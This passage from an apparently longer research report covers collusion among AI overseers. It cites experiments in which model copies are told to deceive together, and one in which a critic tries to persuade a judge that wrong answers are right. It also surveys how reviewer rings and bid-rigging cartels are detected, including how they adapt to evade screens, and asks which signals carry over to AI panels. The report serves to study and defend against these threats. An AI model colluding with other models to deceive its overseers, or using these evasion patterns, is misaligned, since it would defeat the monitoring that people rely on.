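Their proofs cover participants that deceive alone, but they also ran a small test of groups. They took four copies of one Llama model and told one, two or three of them to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the deceivers scored higher than the honest copies once they made up half the group. With a 360-million-parameter expert, the honest copies still scored higher at two against two, and results were mixed with three deceivers. With this smaller expert, a participant also scored better overall by being honest, whatever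 the others did, so a deceiver would have gained by leaving the group. This result comes from only one combination of models, though, and the deceivers followed separate instructions and did not plan together.

### Whether copies respond to rewards as rivals

The main objection to all these schemes, which Drexler's argument also faced, is that copies of one model may share an aim. If they do, they are not rivals, and a bounty gives them little incentive to betray a partner.

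Points affect a model mainly through training, which makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. After training, a model can respond to points only if it learns about them, for instance from its prompt. Cahyono's reviewers, for example, behaved differently when they played for points, but the effect depends on how the model has learned to treat such instructions.

Training can still make copies compete. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the solver and the critic were the same model with different prompts. Training compared several attempts at the same turn, so it could favour a stronger critique even though it hurt the solver. One version of the critic's prompt told it to confirm correct solutions. With that prompt, the critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, when it behaved the same way as a critic told to attack.

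Kenton and colleagues also ran a version that resembles an instructed coalition. They told the solver to give wrong answers and the critic to persuade the judge that those answers were right. At first the critic often missed blatant errors or conceded to faulty maths. After training, the solver's accuracy peaked at roughly the same level as in debates without these instructions. This is good evidence that opposing rewards can override an instruction to cooperate, even between copies of the same model.

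Even with the reward, the critic kept inventing errors, and the weakened judge in this test often believed it. Kenton and colleagues also call their instructions a relatively mild stress test, because a model may drop an instruction in its prompt more easily than a goal it learned in earlier training.

The training setup also affects whether copies learn to trade favours. If training scores each case separately, a model gets no credit for a favour that its partner returns on a later case, so δ between cases is effectively zero. If training rewards totals over many cases, the model can learn to take turns. Rewarding the panel's combined score or keeping whichever version of the model has the highest average score removes the rivalry. Under peer prediction, that version might be the one whose copies all follow the number of lines. Copies also change together, so if a shared habit already takes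 them past the tipping point of 26%, further training would strengthen it.

A bounty also has no effect in training if no overseer ever reports a partner, because there are no reports to reinforce. The designer can stage cases in which a partner proposes a deal and train on the attempts in which the overseer reports it. This teaches the overseer to report deals like the staged ones, but it may not report deals that look different or are never put into words.

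## Detecting reviewer rings in peer review

If nobody reports a coalition, a designer has to look for it in the record of its members' actions. Academic conferences face the same task, and researchers have proposed two ways to find reviewer rings. One is to look for groups of reviewers who bid on each other's papers unusually often. The other is to remove a suspected group's reviews and check how much the outcome changes.

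It is hard to tell how well either works on real rings, because nobody has a reliable list of them. Jecmen, Yoon and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Dataset on Malicious Paper Bidding in Peer Review* that it is nearly impossible to be sure which reviewers at a real conference acted maliciously. Some cases come to light because someone reports them. ICLR (2026), a large machine learning conference, received reports of collusion attempts after a leak revealed the names of authors and reviewers. It investigated the reports and banned those responsible from its community. Without a reliable list of real rings, researchers test detectors by planting artificial ones in data they assume to be honest. The resulting detection rates apply to rings that behave as the researchers expected.

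To see how reviewers might collude, Jecmen and colleagues ran a mock conference in a graduate course on AI. Students bid on 28 invented papers, first honestly and then, in most cases, as members of small rings trying to review each other's work. Of the 31 who completed the second round, 11 bid for their partners' papers and stayed neutral on most others in their field, while nine bid against most of the others. Four bid in a circle, so that each member asked for only one partner's paper. Three agreed with their partners to bid for the same unrelated papers, hoping that only some members of the ring would be assigned them. The students had nothing at stake, but they found several strategies that would produce different bidding patterns.

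### Looking for dense bidding

In their 2024 study, Jecmen and colleagues represented bids as a network. An arrow runs from reviewer A to reviewer B if A bid on at least one of B's papers. A group's density is the number of arrows between its members divided by the number possible. Ten reviewers have 90 possible arrows (10 × 9), so 45 arrows give a density of 0.5. If each of the ten bid on at least one paper by every other member, the density is 1.

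Jecmen and colleagues used two datasets. One contains real bids by 596 reviewers on 526 papers from a 2021 conference on multi-agent systems, and the other contains synthetic bids by 2,483 reviewers on 2,446 published papers. They picked authors at random to be colluders, added bids between them until the group reached a chosen density, and ran several detectors designed to find dense groups.

The simplest detector looks for the group with the most arrows per member, and it consistently flagged far too many reviewers. A second counts how many more arrows a group has than expected if each possible arrow had a one-in-three chance of existing. A third, TellTail, compares the number of mutual bids in a group with the number expected if the same reviewers had bid at random. TellTail had already detected fake Twitter followers, and it reliably found large, dense rings in the real bids.

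The detectors did poorly on smaller rings. When ten colluders bid on all of each other's papers, the best detector's output overlapped the true ring by only 31% on average. The overlap is the number of reviewers in both groups divided by the number in either. For example, a detector that flags ten reviewers, five of them colluders, has an overlap of 5/15, or 33%. No honest group of ten in either dataset was as dense as the ring, but the detectors still failed because they aren't given the ring's size in advance and have to compare a small, dense group with larger, looser ones.

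In one dataset, undetected colluders got to review up to 30% of the ring's papers, and up to 54% of the colluders had at least one paper reviewed by a partner. In the other dataset, these figures were up to 24% and 35%. A ring could also bid in a circle, as some of the students did. The version of TellTail in this study counts only mutual bids, and a circle of three or more has none.

### Why honest specialists look like a ring

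In a narrow field, the same few dozen people write the papers and are qualified to review them, so honest specialists bid on each other's work. AAAI acknowledged in its letter about bidding pacts that reciprocal reviewing "can occur naturally". In their synthetic dataset, Jecmen and colleagues found many groups of four honest reviewers who had each bid on every paper by the other three that they were allowed to review.

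Zhou and colleagues tested this with paired honest and collusive simulations. With 18 colluders among the 140 reviewers, a detector that looks for the densest group flagged 89 people, including 16 of the colluders. When everyone was honest, it flagged 17 of the same 18. Another detector ranks reviewers by how strongly they and a partner favour each other's papers. The average rank of the 18 was in the most suspicious third of reviewers and hardly changed when they colluded.

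Zhou and colleagues formed their rings from people with overlapping expertise, which makes honest and collusive bids look alike. Real colluders would probably choose partners the same way, because a conference is unlikely to assign them papers they know nothing about.

Counting only the strongest bids reduced the confusion. TellTail then flagged about four reviewers, three of them colluders. That is only 18% of the colluders, partly because they belonged to eight separate rings and the detector returns a single group. The improvement also depended on knowing the attack, since the simulated colluders placed the strongest bid on every target. Colluders could hide again by bidding one level lower.

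Ring members don't have to know each other beforehand. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (Xing and Brian, 2026) describes public posts in which reviewers ask strangers to trade bids and high scores. In the paper's simulation, colluders hid their bids among honest ones, spread them around a ring and manipulated the software that matches reviewers to papers by text. No detector's F1 score exceeded 0.322 out of a possible 1. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged reviewers who are colluders. The collusion displaced 70 honest papers but changed the average quality of accepted papers by only 0.002, so a conference could not have noticed it from its overall statistics.

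### Measuring what a group changes

Rabinovitz, Gonen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review*, look at what a suspected group's reviews accomplished rather than at its bids. They borrow the idea from a type of auction that measures a bidder's influence by working out what would have happened without that bidder. They calculate three statistics for each suspected group.

The promotion statistic is how many more of the group's own papers the conference accepts with the group's reviews than without them, divided by the total number of accepted papers. For each paper from outside the group, the suppression statistic takes the average score without the group's reviews and subtracts the average with them, then adds up these differences. The total is high when the group marks down its rivals. The variance statistic is the variance of the scores on each of the group's own papers,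 averaged over those papers. It measures how much reviewers disagree about them, which increases when some scores are inflated and others are honest.

Suppose a conference has six reviewers, A to F, and accepts the two best of four papers. A and B have agreed to praise each other's papers and mark down the rest.

| Paper | Scores | Average | Average without A and B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, by A | B 9, E 5, F 6 | 6.67 | 5.50 |
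| 2, by B | A 9, C 7, D 7 | 7.67 | 7.00 |
| 3, by C | A 3, D 7, E 6 | 5.33 | 6.50 |
| 4, by D | B 4, C 5, F 6 | 5.00 | 5.50 |

The conference accepts papers 1 and 2, both by the colluders. Without A's and B's reviews, paper 3 replaces paper 1. The promotion statistic is therefore (2 − 1)/2, or 50 percentage points. The suppression statistic is (6.50 − 5.33) + (5.50 − 5.00) = 1.67, and the variance statistic is 2.83.

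To tell whether such numbers are unusual, Rabinovitz and colleagues use a permutation test. They draw random groups of the same size from all reviewers and calculate the same statistic for each. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random groups that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random groups).

With 200 random groups, the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005. Rabinovitz and colleagues flag a group if p is below 0.01, so at most one of the 200 random groups can match a flagged group. If honest groups resemble random ones, each test has a false-alarm rate of at most 1%. A conference that acted on a flag from any of the three tests could have a false-alarm rate of up to 3%.

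The example has only 15 possible pairs, so A and B can be compared with all of them. They are the only pair whose own papers lose a place when their reviews are removed, but the p-value is still 1/15, or 0.067. No pair in a conference this small could reach the 0.01 level.

The other two statistics separate the colluders less clearly. A and B have the highest suppression score, but E and F, who are honest, come close with 1.50, mostly because they scored paper 1 much lower than B did. On variance, the pair A and C scores 4.33, well above the pair A and B. A's low score for C's paper spreads that paper's scores as much as B's high score spreads the scores of A's paper.

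### Which rings the tests find

Rabinovitz and colleagues planted rings in two datasets. The larger comes from the 2021 ICLR conference and has 2,594 reviewers in their reconstruction. The smaller, DPR, comes from a peer-review experiment with 136 reviewers.

The rings followed seven strategies. Under full coordination, colluders gave their partners' papers 80% to 100% of the maximum score and rival papers 30% to 40%. Other rings only promoted their own papers or only marked down rivals. Two milder versions shifted scores by 10% or 20% of the maximum. In the last two strategies, colluders either coordinated at random about half the time or changed scores only for papers near the acceptance threshold.

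| Statistic | Ring size for reliable detection, ICLR | Ring size for reliable detection, DPR | Main blind spot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Promotion | About 50 | About 40 | In DPR, rings that only mark down rivals or shift scores mildly |
| Suppression | About 20 | About 10 | Rings of any size that only promote their own papers |
| Variance | 80 or more | Never | Every strategy except full coordination and pure promotion |

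These sizes apply to the strategies that each statistic can detect. In the ICLR data, the promotion statistic also found rings that only marked down rivals, because lower scores for rivals make it easier for the ring's own papers to get in. With all three statistics combined, Rabinovitz and colleagues report near-certain detection at about 20 members in the ICLR data (less than 1% of the reviewer pool), and detection of most strategies at about 25 members in the DPR data (18% of the pool).

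Rabinovitz and colleagues say the variance statistic fails in DPR because colluders take over the reviews of their own papers, leaving no honest scores to disagree with. This is plausible for a ring of 40, which would write about three-quarters of those reviews, but it does not explain the failure for a ring of ten, which would write fewer than one in five.

The high sensitivity to rings of 20 seems to come largely from colluders marking down rivals. In the ICLR data, 20 colluders write about 77 reviews, and on average only one or two of these are of each other's papers. If the colluders give most rivals low scores, the suppression statistic can detect this from the other 75 or so reviews. If they scored rivals honestly, the only evidence of the ring would be the one or two inflated reviews.

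Larger rings are easier to detect, but detection collapses once they make up about half of the reviewers, because the permutation test treats the pool's typical behaviour as normal. If most reviewers collude, most members of the random groups are colluders too, so the ring no longer looks unusual. Detection also weakened when Rabinovitz and colleagues planted ten rings of 150 reviewers each in the ICLR data, which would be 58% of the pool if no one belonged to two rings.

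They compare this limit to a 1988 theorem about secure distributed computing, which also requires an honest majority. The theorem does not cover permutation tests, but any screen that bases its standard of normal behavior on the reviewers themselves can fail when most of them collude. Avoiding this limit requires a measure of paper quality that does not come from the reviewers.

### Searching without a suspect

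The tests require a suspected group, which a conference usually doesn't have. Testing every possible group is impractical because the 2,594 reviewers form about 3.4 million pairs, and a false-alarm rate of 1% would flag some 34,000 honest pairs even before larger groups were tested.

Rabinovitz and colleagues narrow the search by assuming that colluders have similar academic backgrounds. A language model converts each reviewer's research keywords and institutional email domains into a list of numbers, so that similar profiles are close together. A standard clustering method then divides the 6,385 reviewers with profiles into 79 clusters. For each statistic, the software takes the ten most suspicious clusters and adds or removes one reviewer at a time as long as the score improves. It can add reviewers from neighbouring clusters, and a penalty on size makes it less likely to add honest ones.

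Each statistic produces one suspected group. The software combines these groups into a broad list of everyone in at least one group and a narrow list of everyone in at least two. With fully coordinated rings, the broad list had about 80% recall, and its precision levelled off at about 55%. The narrow list had only about 20% recall, but its precision exceeded 90% for larger rings.

The broad list is much less precise for small rings, because it still contains about 150 people. It became statistically significant in every run once the ring had about 30 members. At that size, a recall of 80% means the list includes 24 colluders, so about five in six of the people on it would be honest. The narrow list would accuse fewer honest reviewers, but it reached significance in every run only once the ring had about 120 members.

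Colluders can also make themselves harder to find by splitting into smaller rings. When Rabinovitz and colleagues divided 150 colluders into rings of different sizes, the results depended more on the size of the largest ring than on the total number of colluders. When every ring had fewer than 50 members, the narrow list missed more colluders, but the broad list still caught between 40% and 80% of them.

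Searching through many groups raises the risk that an honest one looks suspicious by chance. To correct for this, Rabinovitz and colleagues compare each list with the highest-scoring of 79 random groups, repeat this 200 times, and require at least two statistics to be significant. This correction may be too weak, because the search tries far more than 79 groups as it adds and removes reviewers and keeps the best, while the random groups are not tuned this way. Still, the search found nothing significant when the data contained no planted ring.

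### How the simulated conference differs from a real one

That last result is less reassuring than it looks. The public ICLR records do not show who reviewed which paper, so Rabinovitz and colleagues assigned the reviews at random. For the search, they also matched reviewers to profiles at random. Honest specialists in this data therefore have no tendency to review each other's papers or to share opinions about them. Honest groups behave like random groups, so the test should produce a false-alarm rate below 1%. The DPR data keeps the real assignments, but the reported false-alarm results are for ICLR.

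At a real conference, ten honest specialists might review many of each other's papers and rate work in their field more highly than outsiders do. Without their reviews, several fewer of their papers might be accepted. Ten reviewers drawn at random from the whole conference would rarely review each other's papers, so the specialists could fail the promotion test without coordinating.

Rabinovitz and colleagues also made colluders 2.5 times as likely as chance to review each other's papers, partly because a smaller boost often produced little manipulation to observe. The multiplier is reasonable, since bidding had a similar effect in Zhou and colleagues' simulation, but the starting probabilities are very different. In the reconstructed ICLR data, a given reviewer has about a 0.15% chance of getting a given paper, and the boost raises this to about 0.4%. Colluders in Zhou and colleagues' much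 smaller conference had a chance of more than 60%.

A real ring that bids on papers would probably review many more of its own members' papers than the rings planted in the ICLR data did. This would strengthen the promotion signal, but matching reviewers to papers by expertise would also make honest specialists look more suspicious. The ICLR results are especially uninformative about pairs like those Xing and Brian describe. Two simulated colluders had less than a 1% chance of reviewing each other's work, so most pairs had no opportunity to leave evidence.

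Rabinovitz and colleagues also made the search for unknown rings easier by drawing each ring from a cluster of similar profiles and its neighbours, which is where the software looks. Colluders who meet online as strangers often pair up by subject, so their research keywords might still put them in the same cluster, but they may work at different institutions. Colluders might also disguise their profiles, just as they can exploit the text-matching software that assigns papers.

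Zhou and colleagues suggest combining evidence from several stages of peer review. An auditor would check whether reviewers bid on each other's papers more than their expertise predicts, are then assigned those papers unusually often, and score them higher than the other reviewers do. They would treat a positive result as a reason to investigate, since it does not prove misconduct.

The permutation test could also compare a group with random groups from the same specialism, matched for how often their members review each other. Honest specialists would then be less likely to stand out, but the honest-majority limit would apply to the specialism instead of the whole conference. Twenty colluders are a tiny share of 2,594 reviewers but a majority in a specialism of 35, where their scores would set the standard for everyone else.

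## Detecting cartels from their bids

Cartel investigators have a record of real colluders, which conferences lack. When a competition authority breaks up a cartel, it often learns which contracts the firms rigged and how, so researchers can test their detectors on confirmed collusion. Many detectors are screens, which are statistics that flag patterns suggesting collusion. Many screens can be computed from bids alone, and governments usually have to publish the bids for public contracts.

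### How widely the bids spread

Suppose five firms bid for each of two road contracts.

| | Bids | Coefficient of variation | Relative distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tender A | 100, 104, 109, 115, 122 | 8.0% | 0.51 |
| Tender B | 110, 114, 115, 115.5, 116 | 2.1% | 4.7 |

The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of all the bids divided by their average. The relative distance is the gap between the two lowest bids divided by the standard deviation of the losing bids. The winning bid is 4 below the next bid in both tenders, but the losing bids have a standard deviation of 7.8 in tender A and only 0.85 in tender B.

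Tender B looks more like the work of a cartel. Competing firms base their bids on their own costs, which differ, so the bids scatter. A firm that has agreed to lose has little reason to estimate the job's cost carefully. It needs a plausible figure above the chosen winner's, so the losing bids bunch together and the coefficient of variation falls. The losers also have to stay clear of the winning bid in case the buyer prefers one of them for reasons other than price, which raises the relative distance. *On suspicious tracks* (Wallimann and Sticher, 2023) cites several studies in which the coefficient of variation fell while a cartel was active, and others from Japan, Canada and Switzerland in which winning bids stood apart from the rest.

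Honest firms can produce the same numbers. If they all buy asphalt from one plant and pay similar wages, their bids will be close together, and with only five bids a wide gap may be chance. It is therefore safer to compare many tenders with others from a period or region that was probably competitive. Imhof and Wallimann (2021) found in *Detecting bid-rigging coalitions in different countries and auction formats* that the normal levels of these measures differ widely between countries, but that collusion moves them in the same direction. They suggest looking more closely at a market if the median coefficient of variation halves.

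### Allowing for costs

Bajari and Ye (2003) proposed two tests that take costs into account. One tests for conditional independence, which means that firms' bids should be unrelated after controlling for everything publicly known about their costs. The other tests for exchangeability, which means that only costs should affect how a firm bids, not which rivals it faces.

To run the tests, an analyst estimates how each firm's bids depend on factors such as its distance from the site and how much other work it has. The part of a bid that these factors don't explain is the residual. If two firms' residuals rise and fall together, the pair fails the independence test. This can happen when a cartel's chosen winner bids unusually high and its partners raise their cover bids to stay above it. The exchangeability test compares how strongly different firms' bids respond to the same costs. If ten extra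 kilometres raise one firm's bid by 1%, they should raise another's by about the same percentage.

Honest firms can fail the independence test if they know something the analyst doesn't. If two competitors both learn that the ground at a site is rocky, both will bid high, and their residuals will move together. This is much like shared error among overseers.

The tests can also miss a well-organised cartel. In *Swimming in Dark Water*, Imhof, Madies and Huber (2026) studied road builders in the Swiss canton of Ticino, who rigged virtually every contract between January 1999 and March 2005. The firms had a written agreement of thirteen articles and met every week to share out the work. They favoured the firms nearest the site and those with the least work in hand, which were also likely to have the lowest costs. Each firm worked out an honest bid before the meeting, and any firm whose bid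 was below the agreed price then raised it. A firm that broke the agreement risked losing its supply of asphalt.

The firm with the lowest costs therefore tended to win and the others tended to rank in order of cost, as they would under competition, but Imhof and colleagues estimate that prices were at least 45% higher. The independence test flagged 17 of 103 pairs of cartel firms, and the exchangeability test flagged 34. After the cartel collapsed, the exchangeability test flagged 14 of 26 pairs, a larger share than during the cartel. The later period had only 40 tenders, so the comparison is rough, but it gives little reason to trust the test in this market.

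Imhof and colleagues think simple dispersion screens would probably have caught the cartel, and Imhof and Wallimann cite an earlier study in which the screens did catch it. The agreement put the firms' bids in the right order but apparently did not reproduce the scatter of competitive bids.

Bajari and Ye's theory also implies that a firm with higher costs should bid higher, but they could not test this. *Testing for Monotone Equilibrium Strategies in Games of Incomplete Information* (2026) provides a test and applies it to auctions for asphalt paving. Ticino's cartel might well have passed this test too, since its bids followed costs.

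### Missing close bids

Another approach is to test whether a firm could have made more money by bidding differently. Chassang, Kawai and colleagues (2022) did this in *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions*, using data on 7,111 public works auctions run by Japanese cities and 78,272 run by a national ministry. For each bid, they calculated the margin by which the firm won or lost, as a share of the reserve price (the most the buyer will pay). Many losing bids were within a few per cent of the winning bid, but very few were extremely close to it.

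That gap is odd because a winner with no close rival could have charged slightly more and still won. Let D(b) be a firm's chance of winning if it bids b, and let c be its cost. Its expected profit is (b − c)D(b). If the firm is competing, a higher bid b′ cannot be more profitable, so

(b − c)D(b) ≥ (b′ − c)D(b′).

Rearranging gives

bD(b) − b′D(b′) ≥ c(D(b) − D(b′)).

Costs are never negative, and a higher bid never improves the chance of winning, so the right-hand side is at least zero and bD(b) ≥ b′D(b′). Raising bids by 1% must therefore cut the chance of winning by at least about 1%. For example, a firm that wins 20% of its auctions should win no more than about 19.8% if it bids 1% higher. If it would still win 20%, it is not maximising its profit from each auction.

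The argument holds whatever firms know about each other and however their costs vary from job to job, as long as the analyst averages over enough auctions. It assumes that firms judge their chances of winning correctly on average and that winning one contract does not change the cost of the next.

Chassang and colleagues also considered lower bids. In about 400 auctions in the city of Tsuchiura, where Chassang and Ortner had earlier found evidence of collusion, bidding 2% less would have raised a firm's share of wins from 22.6% to 66.2%. A firm with costs of 90 would expect a profit of 2.3 (10 × 0.226) from bidding 100 and 5.3 (8 × 0.662) from bidding 98. Competing firms with very thin profit margins might not make such a cut, but thin margins make it even more attractive to raise a bid when no rival is close behind.

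Considering both higher and lower bids therefore reveals more than considering either alone. In Tsuchiura, considering slightly higher bids alone gives an upper limit of 87% on the share of bids that were competitive. Including lower bids and ties, and assuming that firms bid at least 2.5% above their costs, reduces the limit to 40%. Both limits are at the 95% confidence level.

Evidence from known cartels supports the screen. Japan's competition authority investigated four groups of firms that bid in the national auctions. In three groups, the gap disappeared once the investigation started. It remained in the fourth group, which supplied prestressed concrete, but those firms initially denied the charges and seem to have kept colluding for some time. Four groups is a small sample, but the one exception has a plausible explanation.

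### Near ties and taking turns

Some cartels submit close losing bids, so the missing-bids screen does not detect them. Members taking turns winning is another clue, but honest firms may appear to do this too. A firm that has just won a large contract has less spare capacity, so its next job costs more and a less busy rival is likely to win. An honest firm that already holds a contract may also keep winning it because it knows the work.

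*Using Bid Rotation and Incumbency to Detect Collusion* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and colleagues, 2021) separates these explanations by looking only at auctions in which the two lowest bids almost tied. Competing firms' bids depend on their costs, but when two bids are nearly equal, which one is lower is almost random. Narrow winners should therefore have as much work in hand as narrow losers, on average. In a cartel that takes turns, the firm whose turn it is wins even the closest auctions, so narrow winners have less work in hand than narrow losers, on average.

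The method detected a known cartel of dairies around Cincinnati, Ohio. The firms had agreed not to undercut whichever dairy had supplied a school district the year before. In the rigged auctions, narrow winners were significantly more likely than narrow losers to be the previous supplier. The difference was not significant in auctions without any of the accused dairies, although this sample was more than ten times as large.

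Kawai and colleagues then studied municipal auctions in the Tohoku region of Japan, where nobody had prosecuted the firms. Narrow winners there were more often the previous supplier than narrow losers were, and they had less work in hand. Both differences were clear among high bids and mostly insignificant among low ones, which is the pattern collusion would produce if it raised prices. The same comparison can use other facts about the firms. If a cartel divides a region by territory, for example, narrow winners should be closer to the site than narrow losers.

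### Learning the patterns from past cartels

No single screen suits every cartel, so researchers have trained machine-learning models to combine several. They give a model the screens for tenders known to be rigged or competitive, then test it on new tenders. Huber and Imhof (2019), in *Machine learning with screens for detecting bid-rigging cartels*, classified more than 84% of Swiss construction tenders correctly. They could lower the false-alarm rate by requiring stronger evidence, but missed cartels then increased much faster than false alarms fell.

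One honest bidder can hide a cartel from the screens. If an outsider bids 98 in tender B, the coefficient of variation rises from 2.1% to 6.2%, close to the figure for tender A. In *A Machine Learning Approach for Flagging Incomplete Bid-rigging Cartels*, Wallimann, Imhof and Huber (2020) therefore calculate the screens for every group of three or four bids in a tender. They give the model the average, median, highest and lowest value of each screen. The cartel then stands out even with the outsider included, because the lowest coefficient of variation for any four bids is 0.7% in tender B, compared with 6.1% in tender A.

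Imhof and Wallimann look for colluding firms instead of rigged tenders. They take three firms, find all the tenders in which all three bid, and calculate the screens for each tender from those three bids alone. The model then uses summaries of the screens across tenders to classify the three firms as colluding or not.

| Study | What the model classified | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Huber and Imhof | Swiss tenders | Over 84% |
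| Wallimann and colleagues | Swiss tenders with some honest bidders | 67–84%, compared with 61–77% using earlier screens |
| Imhof and Wallimann | Groups of three firms in Okinawa, Japan | 92–95% |
| Imhof and Wallimann | Groups of three firms in Switzerland | 87–91% |
| Imhof and Wallimann | Groups of three firms in Italy | 85–90% |

The results for groups of firms are impressive, particularly because the Italian auctions used a different format, in which the lowest bid does not automatically win. But they probably overstate how well the method would work on a new cartel, because Imhof and Wallimann split the groups at random into training and test sets. Two groups from the same cartel can share two firms and many tenders, so the model may have trained on groups very similar to those in its test set.

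Half of the groups in each test were colluding, but collusion is probably much rarer in practice. Harrington's *Detecting Cartels* (2005) makes this point about most economies. Suppose 5% of 1,000 groups collude and the model correctly classifies 90% of each kind. It flags 45 of the 50 colluding groups but also 95 of the 950 honest ones, so about two-thirds of its flags are false alarms.

Wallimann and Sticher, working for the Swiss Federal Railways, applied cartel-detection models to 1,818 railway tenders in a market with no known cartel. The models had been trained on three convicted Swiss cartels and classified those cartels' tenders correctly about 80% of the time. They flagged between 2.6% and 10.9% of the railway tenders, depending on the method and on how much evidence was required. Nobody knows whether any of these tenders were rigged. Wallimann and Sticher also advise great caution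 in using models trained on another country's data, because local rules affect how a cartel changes the bids.

Newer studies add information about how firms are connected. *Catching Bid-rigging Cartels with Graph Attention Neural Networks* (2025) uses a model designed for network data, and *Recurrent losers* (2026) looks for cover bidding among firms that keep losing.

### Screens that strengthen a cartel

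Firms may learn how a screen works and change their bids to pass it. They may even be able to use it to enforce their agreement. In a two-firm version of an example from *Screening Adaptive Cartels* (Ortner, Chassang and colleagues, 2022), neither firm has any costs, and the buyer pays at most 1 per contract. If both bid 1, each wins half the time and averages 0.5 per contract. A firm that bids slightly less takes almost 1, but its partner then starts a price war and profits fall to zero. The formula for when a coalition holds gives a patience threshold of (1 − 0.5)/(1 − 0), or 0.5, so firms less patient than that cannot collude.

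Now suppose the authority investigates both firms if the winning price suddenly jumps or drops, which is a common sign that a cartel has formed or collapsed. A steady price of 1 doesn't trigger an investigation, but undercutting leads to a price war, an investigation and a penalty. If the penalty is large enough, the screen sustains a cartel between firms that would otherwise be too impatient to stick to the agreement.

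Ortner and colleagues show that safe tests avoid this. A safe test is a screen for which an honest firm's chance of failing shrinks towards zero as the authority collects more bids, whatever the firm's circumstances and even if the firms around it are colluding.

Firms in honest industries will almost certainly pass such a test. The test also creates no new opportunities for collusion, because cartel members cannot use an investigation to punish a firm that leaves. That firm can bid honestly while the authority is watching, and will then almost certainly pass. Its former partners can make only the threats they could have made without the test. The proof covers only tests that judge each firm separately over a long monitoring period.

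Safe tests can also make some existing cartels collapse. Ortner and colleagues show this with a test that flags a firm if it loses or ties by a tiny margin too often. An honest firm pays to prepare each bid, so it must expect a reasonable profit when it wins. If it kept losing narrowly, it would earn more by bidding slightly lower. For example, if a bid costs 2% of the reserve price to prepare, an honest firm should lose or tie by less than 0.1% of the reserve price in at most 5% of auctions (0.1/2).

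If the two firms in a cartel have the same costs, their most profitable plan is for both to bid the reserve price every time, which fails this test. To pass, they have to lower the winning bid in some auctions, so colluding earns them less. If they were only just patient enough to collude before, the smaller profit no longer outweighs the gain from undercutting, and they stop colluding. More patient firms can keep colluding at a lower profit.

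The missing-bids test is also safe if its assumptions about how firms bid hold. The independence test is unsafe because honest firms with private knowledge in common can fail it. An authority can still use an unsafe test to narrow its search, as long as it investigates only firms that also fail a safe one.

Safe tests miss a lot of collusion because they clear any firm whose bids have some honest explanation, however unlikely. Any cartel that knows the test will try to bid like such a firm. In Ortner and colleagues' model, the cartels that survive nearly always pass the tests.

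### What cartels do when they learn about a screen

There is some evidence that real cartels adapt to screening. Authorities often use screens that flag bids that are too close together, and a cartel could avoid these by keeping its bids apart. Ortner and colleagues suggest that this may be why close bids were missing in Tsuchiura, where the firms also seem to have avoided winning bids near the reserve price. They call the evidence suggestive, and some of the same researchers have proposed another explanation, that a go-between helps the cartel coordinate its bids.

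Kawai and Nakabayashi (2024), in *A Field Experiment on Antitrust Compliance*, tested adaptation directly. They studied Japanese government auctions in which the buyer scores each offer by dividing its quality by its price. Their screen again used near ties: when two offers have almost the same score, the winner's price should on average equal the loser's. They identified 240 construction firms whose bids were inconsistent with competition and sent letters to a random subset, explaining the test and telling each firm it had failed.

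After the letters, the test became less able to detect collusion among the firms that received them. If these firms had started to compete, their prices should have fallen and the quality of their proposals should have risen, but there was no significant fall in prices or rise in quality. Instead, losing firms submitted more bids above the secret reserve price, which had no chance of winning. Kawai and Nakabayashi conclude that the firms probably went on colluding and hid the evidence. A modest fall in prices might have gone undetected, but the increase in bids that could not win is hard to explain if the firms had begun competing.

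This does not contradict the theory of safe tests, which predicts that cartels will adapt but assumes a penalty for failing. The letters carried no penalty. Kawai and Nakabayashi contrast their result with earlier cases, involving share dealers on NASDAQ and banks that reported interest rates, in which suspicious behaviour stopped soon after newspapers wrote about it. A private warning seems to have much less effect than publicity.

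Kawai and Nakabayashi argue that, to hide from the screen, the cartels had to lower their winning bids or have the losers bid above the reserve price. Investigators already treat it as a warning sign when qualified firms stop making serious bids, so a cartel that avoids one screen may show up on another. This is a good reason to use several screens together and to be careful about telling suspects exactly which one they failed.

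### What a flag is good for

A flag justifies an investigation but rarely proves guilt. Even the missing-bids test can flag innocent firms that misjudge their rivals, and it cannot distinguish tacit collusion from an explicit agreement. The OECD's *Data screening tools in competition investigations* (2022) reports that authorities mostly use screens to open cases or decide which to pursue first. Many disclose little about their screens so that cartels cannot adapt, which makes it hard to know how often the screens succeed.

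Some successes are public. Switzerland's competition authority opened an investigation in the See-Gaster region in 2013 because of its screens, and the case ended in convictions. Brazil's authority has a system called Cérebro that looks for suspicious bids, similar wording in different firms' documents and clues in the files' metadata. The authority opened its first investigation based on Cérebro's findings in 2018. In both countries, investigators used the screens to decide where to look for evidence.

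Screens are also useful when a cartel member comes forward. Imhof and colleagues point out that informants and firms seeking leniency often know only about the meetings they attended or the contracts they bid for. Investigators can use screens to check whether their account is credible and to estimate how many other contracts the cartel rigged.

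## Which detection signals carry over to AI panels

Close bids look suspicious because each firm has its own costs, so honest bids should differ. Chassang and Ortner note that Bajari and Ye's exchangeability test assumes these costs are private and independent. Judges on a panel instead all assess the same fact, such as whether a software change contains a security hole, so honest judges should agree, and more accurate judges should agree more often. Two judges that err independently and are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of cases (0.9² + 0.1²). If each is right 99% of the time, they agree on 98%.

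A screen for unusually high agreement would flag the best panels first. Kohli's nine judges had no reason to collude, yet they agreed unanimously on 319 of 1,000 items. Because independent judges should rarely make the same mistakes, a designer should look at joint errors instead of agreement, which requires items with known answers.

Designers can create such items, which gives them an advantage over regulators. They can plant cases, repeat them in fresh sessions, hide who is involved and choose at random which overseers sit together. A competition authority cannot plant a road contract whose honest price it already knows, make firms forget a contract and bid for it again, or decide at random which firms compete.

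### The signals one by one

Judgements marked "inferred" come from reasoning about how panels work. The two without that mark also rest on measurements of ordinary AI judges.

| Signal | What it measures at its source | Counterpart in AI verdicts | Assumption that may break | Judgement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low dispersion | How tightly bids cluster | How often overseers agree | Honest participants differ | Does not carry over |
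| Conditional independence | Whether two firms' bids move together after allowing for known costs | Whether two overseers miss the same flaws more often than their miss rates and the difficulty of the cases predict | Honest overseers make unrelated errors | Needs changing |
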